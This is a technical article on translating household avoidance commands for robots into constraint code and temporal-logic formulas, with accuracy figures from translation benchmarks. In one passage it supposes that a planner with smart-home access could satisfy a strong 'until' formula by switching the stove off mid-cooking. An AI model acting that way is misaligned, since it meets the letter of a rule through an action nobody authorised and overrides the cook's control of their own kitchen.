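All three test requirements included numbers. In the first, the spacecraft must observe its target from no more than 30 m away for at least 15,000 seconds. In the second, it must be at a given point 20 m from the target midway through the flight. The third limits its manoeuvres to 2 mm/s in the first half of the flight and keeps it behind the target for the first 75 per cent. These requirements are harder to formulate than "stay away from the stove", but the language model has much less to guess.

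The researchers ran 100 trials of each requirement in four set-ups. They counted a trial as a success if the code ran and the trajectory met the requirement.

| Set-up | Observe within 30 m | Pass through a point | Limit manoeuvres and stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, no mathematical description | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| One stage, with the description | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Two stages, description in the first only | 91% | 51% | 90% |
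| Two stages, description in both | 93% | 96% | 91% |

The mathematical description made far more difference than the number of stages. Going straight to code did slightly better than writing a formula first. Brosius and colleagues think this is because the requirements were simple. They expect two stages to help with harder ones, which is plausible but untested.

The 51 per cent figure is more useful for avoidance commands. In that set-up, the second model received the formula without the description that explained it, and the researchers suspect that small but crucial details were lost. A household robot could lose information in the same way if one model wrote "0.5 m from the stove" and the model turning it into code had to guess whether to measure to the robot's edge or its centre.

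### Can people check the distance by reading the code?

*Don't Do That!* presents readability as an advantage of generated code, since "domain experts can audit or tweak it" without retraining anything. The kitchen function states its distance explicitly, as `< 0.15`, whereas a distance that results from a cost map, a blur and several weights can't be traced to a single line. A language model may have guessed the 0.15, but a person who disagrees can find it and change it before the robot moves.

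This protects the cook only if somebody reads the code and understands it. A cook carrying pans won't, and the paper mentions domain experts rather than cooks. Even experts can miss mistakes when they read code. STPR's printed camera function subtracts the camera's direction from the direction of a position and forbids the position if the difference is less than 0.4 radians. Python reports directions between −3.14 and 3.14 radians, so the values jump where the two ends of that range meet.

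The camera in the test points at 2.30 radians, and its view ends at 2.70, before the jump at 3.14. If somebody turned the camera to 3.0 radians, its view would extend to 3.4, and the function would let the robot cross the part beyond 3.14, which is almost a third of the view. Few readers would look for this error, because the code is short and well commented, and it worked in every test.

The spacecraft paper contains a similar slip. For "stay behind the target for the first 75 per cent", the example code loops over 150 time steps but checks the midpoint of the flight each time. As written, this imposes the same condition 150 times and leaves the rest of the flight unconstrained. It may only be a typing error in a table, since the trials tested how the trajectory behaved, but it appeared in a published paper whose readers are experts in this kind of code.

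The cook can check the constraint without reading the code, because a program can run the function on every cell of the floor plan and colour the forbidden cells red. A kitchen of 4 by 3 m with 5 cm cells needs 4,800 evaluations, which is very little work for a computer. If a 6 m radius turns the whole kitchen red, the cook will notice at once. The map also has to include the planner's own clearance. *Don't Do That!* describes the hole's region as having an added safety radius, but the printed function tests only the hole's exact radius of 0.5 m. A map drawn from the function alone would therefore show a smaller region than the one the robot avoids.

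A program can draw any keep-out region on a map, including one that comes from a single margin in a form. The advantage of constraint code is that an engineer can find out why the region is too large and fix the cause.

Finding the cause of an error is easier if the constants have clear names and known origins. The constants in STPR's functions have clear names, such as `hole_radius` and `near_clip`, but their origins are harder to trace. `H_0` appears in both the prompt and the environment file, with a value of 1000 in one and 5000 in the other, and a line such as `H_0 = 1000` doesn't show the conflict. The language model could add a comment to justify each number, but if it guessed the number, it may well guess the justification too. It would be more useful for the software to record whether each number came from the speaker, a manual, a sensor or the model.

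The formula can also be wrong even if it looks plausible. Exponential decay describes radiant heat in a room poorly because air absorbs very little of it over a few metres. The inverse-square law is better, but it assumes a small source that radiates equally in all directions. An oven door isn't small compared with the distance to a robot half a metre away, and it radiates mostly forwards. *Fire as a Service* (2026), which adds realistic fires to robot simulators, measures the radiation that reaches each 0.4 m square of floor. Its fires produce lopsided heat fields that the inverse-square law can't reproduce.

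In STPR's environment file, a wall stands about 0.4 m from the centre of the fireplace. A formula that depends only on distance also excludes the floor behind that wall, where the wall would shield the robot from the fire.

A robot that maps the heat around it doesn't need a formula for how heat fades with distance. In *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026), a robot estimates the radiation around a heat source and uses the estimate to plan its route. Someone still has to set the radiation level that counts as dangerous, and a lower level makes the robot take a longer detour.

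The best argument for readable code is that engineers can correct a wrong formula. An engineer who knows some physics can replace the exponential formula in the code, which also improves the distances for other fires. If a form contains only "6.0 m", the engineer can change the number but can't tell what was wrong with it.

That works only if people correct the cause of the error. Suppose the owner wants the robot to stay 3 feet from a hot stove, the same distance children are taught to keep. With the exponential formula, the owner can get 3 feet by raising the safe intensity from 50 to 633. The robot then keeps the distance the owner wanted, but the code now labels heat as "safe" at more than twelve times the previous intensity.

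## Duration as a formula: always, until, while and for ten minutes

A function such as `forbidden(x, y, door_temp, cook_present)` checks one moment at a time. It can express "stay away while the stove is hot", but not "stay away until the stove is off". The "until" ban ends once the stove is turned off, even if the stove comes on again later, and a function that receives only the current readings can't distinguish the first time the stove is on from the second. Temporal logics can express both bans because they describe a whole run of the robot.

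### Four operators and a clock

LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for the order in which statements are true over time. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements such as *near* (the robot is near the stove), *hot* and *off*. A run is an endless sequence of steps, and each proposition is either true or false at each step. Four operators connect the steps:

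| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,p$ (always) | $p$ is true now and at every later step |
| $\mathbf{F}\,p$ (eventually) | $p$ is true now or at some later step |
| $\mathbf{X}\,p$ (next) | $p$ is true at the next step |
| $p\ \mathbf{U}\ q$ (until) | $q$ is true now or at some later step, and $p$ is true at every step before that |

With $\neg$ for "not", "never near the stove" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$.

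None of these operators measures seconds. To express "for ten minutes" in LTL, an engineer would have to chain "next" 600 times and make every step last exactly one second. If someone later sped the software up to ten steps per second, the same formula would end the ban after one minute.

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds clock intervals to the operators. The formula $\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,p$ means that $p$ is true for the next 600 seconds. STL also allows measured quantities, so a formula can contain "distance at least 0.5 m" instead of "not near".

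Much of the early work on STL concerned electronic circuits. In an example from Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a signal has to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. The same form suits a robot that is already beside the stove when the cook speaks. Such a robot breaks $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$ at the first step, before it has had any chance to obey. The formula

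$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,\neg near$$

gives it up to 30 seconds to leave and then keeps it away for ten minutes.

### One evening, four formulas

Suppose the cook says "stay away from the stove" at 18:20. Here are four things this could mean:

- never be near it: $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$
- don't be near it until it is off: $\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ off$
- don't be near it whenever it is hot: $\mathbf{G}(hot \rightarrow \neg near)$
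- don't be near it for 600 seconds: $\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,\neg near$

The stove has been on since 18:00. As before, the cook turns it off at 18:40 and it is cool by 19:10, but this time somebody turns it on again at 20:00 to boil water. The table shows which formulas the robot breaks if it visits the stove once, at the time given.

| Visit | Stove | Never | Until off | Whenever hot | For 600 s |
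|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25 | on, hot | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 18:35 | on, hot | broken | broken | broken | kept |
| 18:50 | off, still hot | broken | kept | broken | kept |
| 19:30 | off, cool | broken | kept | kept | kept |
| 20:10 | on again, hot | broken | kept | broken | kept |

The first visit is the only one that every reading forbids. At 18:35 the ten minutes are over, but the cook is still at the stove. At 18:50 a robot that follows the "until" formula may drive up to a hot oven door. It may do so again at 20:10, because the "until" ban ended at 18:40 and doesn't restart. Most cooks would want a cleaning visit like the one at 19:30, which only "never" rules out.

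"While it's hot" can mean every time the stove heats up, as in the third formula, or only during this evening's cooking. The formula for this evening alone is $\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ cool$, which forbids the visit at 18:50 but allows the one at 20:10.

A robot can also break the recurring version of the formula without moving, for example if it is sweeping in front of a cold stove at 20:03 and the door becomes hot. An engineer can prevent this by adding a grace period or by keeping the robot away from cold stoves too, but the second option makes the condition pointless.

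The table treats each visit as the only one because a single visit makes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$ false for the whole run. If a planner checks only whether the formula is true, keeping the robot away for the rest of the evening no longer changes the result. Some planners therefore minimize the violation when they can't avoid one, such as the one in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

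### If nobody turns the stove off

Suppose the cook leaves a stock simmering and never turns the stove off. The robot stays away the whole time, yet $\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ off$ is false, because this "until", called the strong "until", requires $off$ to become true at some point. But the cook only asked the robot to keep its distance and didn't make it responsible for the stove being turned off.

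The weak "until", written $\mathbf{W}$, drops that requirement. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page of formula templates, defines it as

$$p\ \mathbf{W}\ q = (\mathbf{G}\,p) \lor (p\ \mathbf{U}\ q),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The robot has to stay away until the stove is off, and if the stove is never off, it has to stay away forever.

A planner that has to guarantee its formula can't guarantee the strong version if the robot has no way to turn the stove off, and it may report that no plan exists. If the robot can control appliances through a smart-home system, the planner could satisfy the strong version by switching the stove off while dinner is cooking.

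The strong version also causes trouble when an engineer checks a recording afterwards. Under Maler and Ničković's definition, "until" is satisfied only if the second part becomes true before the recording ends. A log that stops at 18:39 would therefore count as a violation, even if the robot had spent the evening in another room.

The same reference page has a third version, for bans that apply "before" an event:

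$$\mathbf{F}\,off \rightarrow (\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ off).$$

This formula applies only if the stove is off at some point. *Property Specification Scopes* explains the convention behind it: if the event that limits a rule never happens, the rule counts as satisfied. The three versions agree on every evening when somebody turns the stove off, but they differ if nobody ever does:

| Formula | Robot stays away | Robot drives up to the stove |
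|---|---|---|
| Strong "until" | broken | broken |
| Weak "until" | kept | broken |
| "Before" | kept | kept |

Only the weak version matches what the cook asked for. A cautious robot would also stay away under the "before" version, because someone might still turn the stove off. But if the stove stays on in the planner's model, the planner could send the robot straight to it.

Many people who learn LTL assume that its "until" is weak. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to explain formulas about coloured lights or a locomotive. About half of the 57 students in one round made this mistake, as did 9 of 11 in a later round, but only two of the 29 researchers did, though each researcher answered fewer questions. An engineer who approves $\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ off$ may therefore have in mind a different meaning from the one the planner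 uses.

People made more mistakes when they wrote formulas themselves. The students got 47 per cent of these answers wrong in both rounds, and the researchers 28 per cent. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without it, $hot \rightarrow \neg near$ applies only to the first step, so a robot that is away from the hot stove at 18:20 may drive up to it at 18:21. Programs that translate sentences into temporal logic can make such mistakes too.

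### Catalogues of recurring forms

Engineers often reuse templates for common requirements instead of writing each formula from scratch. The best-known collection is in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. They gathered 555 formal requirements from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects, and 511 of these (92 per cent) fitted one of their patterns. Most of the 555 concerned software and hardware, such as communication protocols and avionics.

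Prohibitions use the absence pattern, for which *Absence Property Pattern* lists "Never" as another name. But "never" can apply to just part of a run, and Dwyer and colleagues call that part the scope. The table gives the five scopes, where $P$ is the forbidden state, $Q$ starts the ban and $R$ ends it.

| Scope | A kitchen version | Formula | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | never go near the stove | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg P$ | 41 |
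| Before $R$ | keep away before I turn it off | $\mathbf{F}R \rightarrow (\neg P\ \mathbf{U}\ R)$ | 5 |
| After $Q$ | once I start cooking, keep away for good | $\mathbf{G}(Q \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg P)$ | 12 |
| Between $Q$ and $R$ | keep away from when I start until I finish | $\mathbf{G}((Q \land \neg R \land \mathbf{F}R) \rightarrow (\neg P\ \mathbf{U}\ R))$ | 18 |
| After $Q$ until $R$ | the same, even if I never finish | $\mathbf{G}((Q \land \neg R) \rightarrow (\neg P\ \mathbf{W}\ R))$ | 9 |

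So 44 of the 85 prohibitions applied to only part of the run, compared with about a seventh of all the requirements that fitted a pattern. This shows that engineers often limit a prohibition to part of the run when they write it out in full. It is weak evidence about cooks, who give spoken commands in a hurry rather than writing specifications for communication protocols.

The catalogue may also have changed what people wrote. Among requirements from the researchers and their circle, the share with a limited scope rose from 5 per cent before the catalogue to 33 per cent afterwards. People may state limits more often when a template has a place for them, or the later projects may have been different.

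The scopes include the moment a ban starts but not the moment it ends. *Property Specification Pattern Notes* shows how to exempt the starting moment. That exemption gives a robot already at the stove only one step to leave, which could be a tenth of a second.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, built a similar catalogue for mobile robots. They searched 306 papers from four major robotics venues, found 245 requirements in ordinary language and derived 22 patterns from them. Six of these concern avoidance:

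- Global avoidance is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$.
- Future avoidance bans a place for good once some event has happened.
- Past avoidance bans a place until some condition is true.
- Three "restricted" patterns set a maximum, minimum or exact number of visits. The minimum is an odd kind of avoidance, since it obliges the robot to go there.

Past avoidance uses the strong "until", which requires $l_1$ to happen, but the example beside it is weaker. The example begins "If the robot enters location $l_1$", so a robot that never enters $l_1$ complies with the sentence but breaks the formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) also uses the strong form for its "avoid until" pattern. It lists past avoidance and Dwyer and colleagues' precedence pattern as the corresponding older patterns, but the precedence template uses the weak form. An engineer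 who picks a template by name could easily miss this difference.

Several everyday phrases don't fit the avoidance patterns for robots:

- "For ten minutes" has no template because none of them contains a clock. An engineer can work around this with a software timer that sets a proposition such as *time_up*, and then write $\neg near\ \mathbf{W}\ time\_up$. The ten minutes are then in the timer's settings and not in the formula.
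- "For now" and "for a bit" name no event that could fill the slot for the end of the ban.
- "Don't hang around the stove" limits how long each visit lasts, while the restricted patterns limit how many visits there are.
- "Try to keep away from the stove" calls for a soft cost, but these formulas are either true or false.
- "Keep away whenever it's hot" comes closest to future avoidance, but that pattern would ban the robot for good after the first hot meal.

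The last phrase does fit Dwyer and colleagues' "after $Q$ until $R$". It is also equivalent to $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(near \land hot)$, which means that $near$ and $hot$ are never true at the same time. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, one robot's catalogue of patterns can't produce formulas of this kind, so a separate translator handles them.

Other researchers have extended Dwyer and colleagues' patterns to real time, but robotics mostly uses LTL. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) uses LTL for that reason, citing surveys that found it was the most common logic for robot requirements.

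Even the people who design such patterns don't always agree on which one fits a requirement. Two members of Menghi's team independently matched patterns to 436 requirements from robot development tools. They judged that the patterns couldn't express 66 of them, and at least one of them found another 102 ambiguous. Of the remaining 268, which both considered clear, they chose the same patterns for 112, fewer than half, and different ones for 156. Some of the different choices may describe the same behaviour, but the disagreement suggests that the wording of a requirement often doesn't determine the formula.

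### The distance inside "near"

The formula $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$ doesn't specify how close "near" is. It is the same whether the software sets *near* to true within 0.3 m or 3 m, and whether it measures to the robot's centre or its edge. A proof that the robot never breaks the formula would hold for any of these definitions, including one that lets the robot come within a centimetre of the oven door.

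*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, by Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, describes a system that specifies duration and distance separately. A language model writes an LTL formula with terms such as "near" and "pick", and a separate threshold sets how large a region around an object counts as near. An engineer can set one threshold for everything or let the language model infer it from the instruction. Before the robot moves, the user can check which objects the program has picked out and the order of its actions. This check would show that the program had chosen the wrong stove or left out an "until", but it probably wouldn't reveal a wrong distance.

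A single threshold has to define both destinations and bans, such as "at the counter" and "away from the stove". Suppose the cook says "go to the counter, but stay away from the stove" in the 1.2 m aisle, and the software measures to the robot's centre, which is 0.25 m from its edge. With a threshold of 0.5 m, the robot can obey by stopping with its centre between 0.7 and 0.95 m from the stove. With a threshold of 1 m, the command is impossible, because the robot's body prevents its centre from getting more than 0.95 m from the stove.

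An STL formula can contain the distance itself:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,(d \ge 0.5),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres between the stove and the robot's edge. Both the half metre and the ten minutes are now visible to anyone who reads the formula, although somebody still had to choose them.

With a measured distance, software can also calculate how comfortably the robot kept the rule. This is called robustness, and Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, define it step by step. For "distance at least 0.5 m", the robustness at one moment is the distance minus 0.5 m. For "always", it is the lowest of these values over the whole interval. If the robot's distances are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 m, the result is

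$$\min(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0.4) = 0.1 \text{ m}.$$

A positive result means that the robot kept the rule, and a negative result means that it broke the rule. The size of the result is the worst-case slack. Donzé and colleagues prove that any other run also keeps the rule if its values differ from this run's by less than 0.1 m at every moment. So even if the measured positions were off by 5 cm, the robot kept the rule at all four measurements.

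The robot may have come closer between measurements. If they are two seconds apart and the robot drives at 0.3 m/s, it could have gone from 0.8 m to 0.4 m and back to 0.6 m without the 0.4 m being recorded. Donzé and colleagues' method joins the measurements with straight lines, so it would still give a slack of 0.1 m. Measuring more often solves most of this problem.

Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so it is −0.2 m both for a robot that spends one second 0.3 m from the stove and for one that spends the full ten minutes there. A cook would probably forgive only the first. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* compares this kind of robustness with several others that measure slack in time.

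Conditions on temperature add a problem with units. Suppose the robot has to keep 0.5 m away whenever the oven door is at 50 °C or more. The robustness at each moment is then the larger of two numbers,

$$\max(50 - T,\ d - 0.5),$$

where $T$ is the door's temperature. A robot touching a door at 45 °C scores 5, while one that keeps 0.6 m from a door at 200 °C scores 0.1. A planner that looks for the highest score would much prefer the first situation, unless an engineer has decided how many degrees are worth a metre.

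Robustness also measures slack only against the distance written in the formula. If the cook would have wanted 0.7 m, the same four distances give a robustness of −0.1 m when measured against that distance.

### What silence about time implies

"Stay away from the stove" contains neither "always" nor "until", so somebody has to choose the duration as well as the distance. The catalogues suggest "always", since *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* translates "avoid" on its own as $\mathbf{G}\,\neg a$.

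This default is reasonable because the command gives no end, so any end the software adds is a guess. Ending the ban too early is also the worse mistake, because the robot can trip somebody carrying boiling water, whereas ending it too late leaves the floor greasy. And the cook can lift the ban at any time by saying, for example, "you can go back now".

That works only if the cook remembers the ban, and a strip of floor that the robot has stopped cleaning is easier to overlook than a robot in front of the stove. Standing bans also accumulate, so a household that gives one a week would have 52 after a year, many of them about spills wiped up long ago.

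The argument for reading "stay away" as "for this task" starts from the speaker's reason for saying it. A cook who tells an adult guest to stay away from the stove usually means while the cooking lasts, but a parent who tells a toddler the same thing means it as a standing rule, because the toddler, unlike the guest, can't judge when the stove is safe again. If the cook is worried about tripping over a robot vacuum, the vacuum is like the guest, since the worry ends with the cooking. If the worry is heat, a vacuum without a temperature sensor is more like the toddler.

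"Always" often means "for this task". Menghi and colleagues describe global avoidance as a condition that holds "throughout the mission". *T^3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses STL to check plans written by a language model. One of its instructions tells a robot to "always avoid touching the walls" and to finish in less than 30 seconds, so "always" covers half a minute at most. If the software deletes its formulas when a task ends, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$ stops applying then too. The formula doesn't specify whether it should be kept after the task, so an engineer who chooses "always" has to decide that separately.

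A ban that lasts for one task can be too short or too long in the kitchen, because its length depends on the robot's schedule and not on when the stove is in use. If the robot finishes vacuuming at 18:30 and starts mopping at 18:32, the ban ends while the cook is still at the stove. If it is cleaning the whole house until 21:00, the ban outlasts the cooking by more than two hours. The ban correctly doesn't apply to the night-time clean, because that is a new task.

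If the robot can sense the reason for the ban, a condition is better than either default. The formula

$$\mathbf{G}\big((hot \lor cook\_present) \rightarrow \neg near\big)$$

forbids four of the five visits in the timeline and allows the one at 19:30, provided that nobody is at the stove then. If the robot can't sense the reason, "always" is the safer choice for a hazard such as heat, and "for this task" is more sensible for a nuisance such as noise. The robot then has to know which of the two the cook had in mind.

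The wording of some commands shows whether they are meant to last. "From now on, keep away from the stove" and "the nursery is off limits" create standing rules, while "not now, I'm cooking" and "keep out of the kitchen tonight" are temporary. "When you mop, stay away from the stove" is a standing rule that applies only during one kind of task, written as $\mathbf{G}(mopping \rightarrow \neg near)$.

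An adjective can also imply when a command ends. "Stay away from the wet paint" stops applying once the paint is dry. "Stay away from the hot stove" is less clear, since "hot" may be the reason for the command or may only identify which of two stoves the cook means.

"Always" can mean something weaker than $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$. In "always stay away from the stove when I'm cooking", it means every time the speaker is cooking, so the robot may clean there when the speaker isn't cooking.

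## How well sentences are translated into temporal logic

Suppose the cook includes an end point and says "stay away from the stove until it's off". Software still has to translate the sentence into $\neg near\ \mathbf{W}\ off$, rather than $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$, which drops the end point, or a formula about the wrong object, such as the fridge. Published accuracies for this kind of translation vary widely and mean little without the details of each test. One program scored 99 per cent on a dataset when its training included examples from that dataset, and 21 per cent when it didn't.

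### Four steps from sentence to formula

Lang2LTL, the system Liu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), translates commands such as "stay away from the stove until you've been to the charging dock" into temporal logic. Many other systems divide the work of translation in the same way.

1. A large language model, GPT-4, picks out the phrases that name places: "the stove" and "the charging dock".
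2. The software matches each phrase with an entry in the robot's map database and replaces it with a letter. This leaves the skeleton "stay away from A until you've been to B".
3. A much smaller language model translates the skeleton into $\neg A\ \mathbf{W}\ B$.
4. The software puts the places back, which gives $\neg stove\ \mathbf{W}\ dock$.

The model in the third step receives letters instead of names like "stove" or "dock", so it can be trained on commands about shops and banks and still work in a kitchen. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands with their formulas, covering 15 patterns adapted from the catalogue of Menghi and colleagues. They expanded these to 49,655 sentences with 2,125 different formulas by swapping the letters.

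Lang2LTL translated 81.83 per cent of test commands correctly in 21 cities that it had no language data for. Finding the phrases and matching them to places each worked about 98 per cent of the time. If those figures apply to whole commands and the errors are independent, the two steps together would get 96 per cent right, so most of the failures must come from translating the skeleton. Accuracy was lower, at 78 and 49 per cent, on two sets of crowd-sourced commands from earlier projects.

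Liu and colleagues also gave 58 commands to a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces. The system handled 52 correctly, including 12 impossible commands, which it refused. A system in which a language model writes Python code instead of a formula correctly handled 23 of those 52.

The matching step always returns the most similar database entry, even if none fits. It is designed for places, so "hot" and "off" have no entries to match. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Argenziano, Umili and colleagues, 2025) added symbols for conditions and actions to use Lang2LTL with vineyard robots. The paper notes that Lang2LTL still depends on fixed patterns and struggles with formulas unlike those it was trained on. That could affect the cook, because none of the 15 patterns has the form $\mathbf{G}(hot \rightarrow \neg near)$.

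### The safety chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, applies this kind of translation to robots whose plans come from a language model. A person writes the prohibitions in English, GPT-4 translates them into linear temporal logic, and experts check the formulas. The software then builds an automaton, a state machine that tracks what the robot has done and which next actions would break a formula. The software blocks those actions, sends the language model the reason, and prompts it for a new plan.

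In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The language model's first plan is to go straight to the bathroom, and its second is to go straight to the living room. The software blocks both. The third plan is to go to the bedroom first, and it succeeds.

The researchers tested 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints covered only the order in which the robot entered four rooms. The other also covered what the robot did with objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

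| Set-up | Rooms: no violation | Rooms: task done | Objects: no violation | Objects: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the constraints | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Constraints in its prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100 per cent in the last row is expected, because the automaton blocks every action that would break a formula and the simulator supplies perfect information about which statements are true. The violations in the row above come from wrong formulas, which makes that row more informative about translation. Wrong formulas also seem to have blocked harmless actions, since the robot completed only 76 per cent of the room tasks.

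The room constraints were deliberately simple, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom", yet they led to more violations than the varied sentences about objects. "Before" may be harder to translate than it looks, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

In tests on a real robot with up to ten constraints, the safety chip again prevented every violation. The language model with the constraints in its prompt avoided violations in only 34 per cent of runs, and in no run with more than five constraints. These results strongly support enforcing bans outside the language model, as long as the formulas are right.

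Yang and colleagues rely on experts to check the formulas, citing evidence that checking a formula is easier than writing one. In that evidence, a study by Greenman and colleagues, researchers made mistakes in 15 per cent of their answers when they put formulas into English and in 28 per cent when they wrote formulas. Checking does look easier, but 15 per cent is still a lot for a safety check. The real rate may be lower, because the questions were chosen because people had got them wrong before.

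### Restricting what a translator can write

A language model that writes formulas freely can leave out a bracket or invent a symbol. Newer translators each prevent these errors by restricting the output in a different way.

*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a system that restricts its models' choices both when finding phrases in a sentence and when writing the formula. One model labels each word with a number from 0 to 5, where 0 means that the word belongs to no phrase. "The stove" and a later "it" can share a number. A second model writes the formula one token (a word or symbol) at a time, and a grammar rules out every token that can't legally come next, leaving between 1 and 20 options instead of 32,182.

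If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $L$ is the set of legal tokens, the probability of a legal token is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in L} e^{z_u}},$$

and every other token has a probability of zero. Suppose "until" scores 2, "and" scores 1, and a closing bracket that would be illegal at this point scores 3. Without the grammar, "until" has a probability of 24 per cent and the bracket would win. With the grammar, "until" rises to 73 per cent. The grammar doesn't help the model choose between "until" and "and", because both are legal.

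After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT translated between 99.1 and 99.9 per cent of sentences correctly on three datasets. But each dataset has thousands of sentences and few distinct formulas, as few as 39 for 2,130 sentences. English and colleagues also left one dataset out of training and then tested GraFT on it. Accuracy was 63, 41 or 21 per cent, depending on the dataset. GraFT scored 21 per cent on the same dataset where it had scored 99.1 per cent in the first test.

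*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, from ETH Zurich, describes a method in which a model answers fixed questions instead of generating text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the model answers four questions: whether there is a place to visit, which place that is, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place that is. A fixed program then combines the answers into $\mathbf{F}\,street\_5 \land \mathbf{G}\,\neg parking\_lot\_2$. The model answers all the questions at once, which takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough for a household robot.

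A list of questions can't cover every nested formula, so the researchers built a second version that fills in the formula from the outside inwards. For example, a rule might require the robot to stay out of parking lot 2 from each visit to street 5 until it reaches house 4. The model first chooses "always", then "implies", then *street_5* and "until", and so on. An early mistake affects everything nested inside it. If the first symbol isn't "always", the whole rule may apply only at the start.

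The researchers counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. They compared their method with small language models trained on the same data and with two large commercial models, which received rules and examples in the prompt.

| Test | Fixed questions or levels | Best small language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
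| Formula shapes absent from training | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Mine rover, paraphrased commands | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Even the best current models got about a quarter of the unfamiliar formula shapes wrong. The mine rover's commands are easier because the researchers designed the patterns, the places and the questions together. In the errands test, the questions could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so almost all the errors came from wrong answers rather than missing questions.

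A third approach uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to limit the error rate. The method first tests a model on sentences with known answers. For a new sentence, it keeps every answer that isn't too unlikely by the standard of those tests. With a target of 95 per cent, the answers it keeps include the correct one for at least 95 per cent of sentences on average, provided the new sentences resemble the test sentences. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ConformalNL2LTL that uses this method to build a formula by answering questions. If its confidence is below a threshold the user sets, the system asks a person.

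The guarantee is an average over all sentences. If 4 per cent of a household's commands are bans with no stated duration, a translator could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 95 per cent target. A translation also counts as correct if it matches the reference formula, so if people consistently made the same mistake in those formulas, translations that repeated it would count as correct.

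### Three ways to score a formula

The simplest test of a translation is whether it matches the reference formula symbol for symbol. A more lenient test is whether the two formulas are logically equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same runs. A third test is whether the translation correctly classifies example runs as allowed or forbidden.

Suppose the reference formula is $\mathbf{G}(hot \rightarrow \neg near)$, and two example runs come from the evening when the stove turns off at 18:40 and on again at 20:00. In the good run, the robot visits the stove only at 19:30, when the stove is cool. In the bad run, it visits at 18:25, during cooking.

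| Translation | Same string | Logically equivalent | Right on both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(near \land hot)$ | no | yes | yes |
| $\neg near\ \mathbf{U}\ off$ | no | no | yes |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\neg near$ | no | no | no |

A string comparison would reject the first translation even though it is fine. The second translation passes on both example runs, even though it would let the robot drive up to a hot stove at 18:50 or 20:10. Example runs reveal an error in duration only if the robot does something in them that one formula allows and the other forbids. Logical equivalence is the best of the three tests when a reference formula is available, but it can't show whether the reference is what the speaker meant.

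VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English, Walker and colleagues, has about 22,000 sentences from three settings: a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. Each sentence comes with one good run and one bad run. The benchmark also includes the correct answer for each step of the pipeline, so researchers can see where a translation goes wrong.

The best of three existing systems, NL2TL, translated every skeleton correctly when given the right placeholders. Scores were much lower when software also had to link the phrases to symbols in the scene.

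| | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton translated correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All phrases in a sentence linked correctly | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Complete formula correct | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The second row gives the best result from six combinations of prompt and model. Oddly, the third row is higher than the second for the traffic lights and the warehouse. Either the linking test is stricter than the formula needs, or some wrong links still pass. Accuracy clearly drops, though the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The language models that did the linking, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are also far behind current ones.

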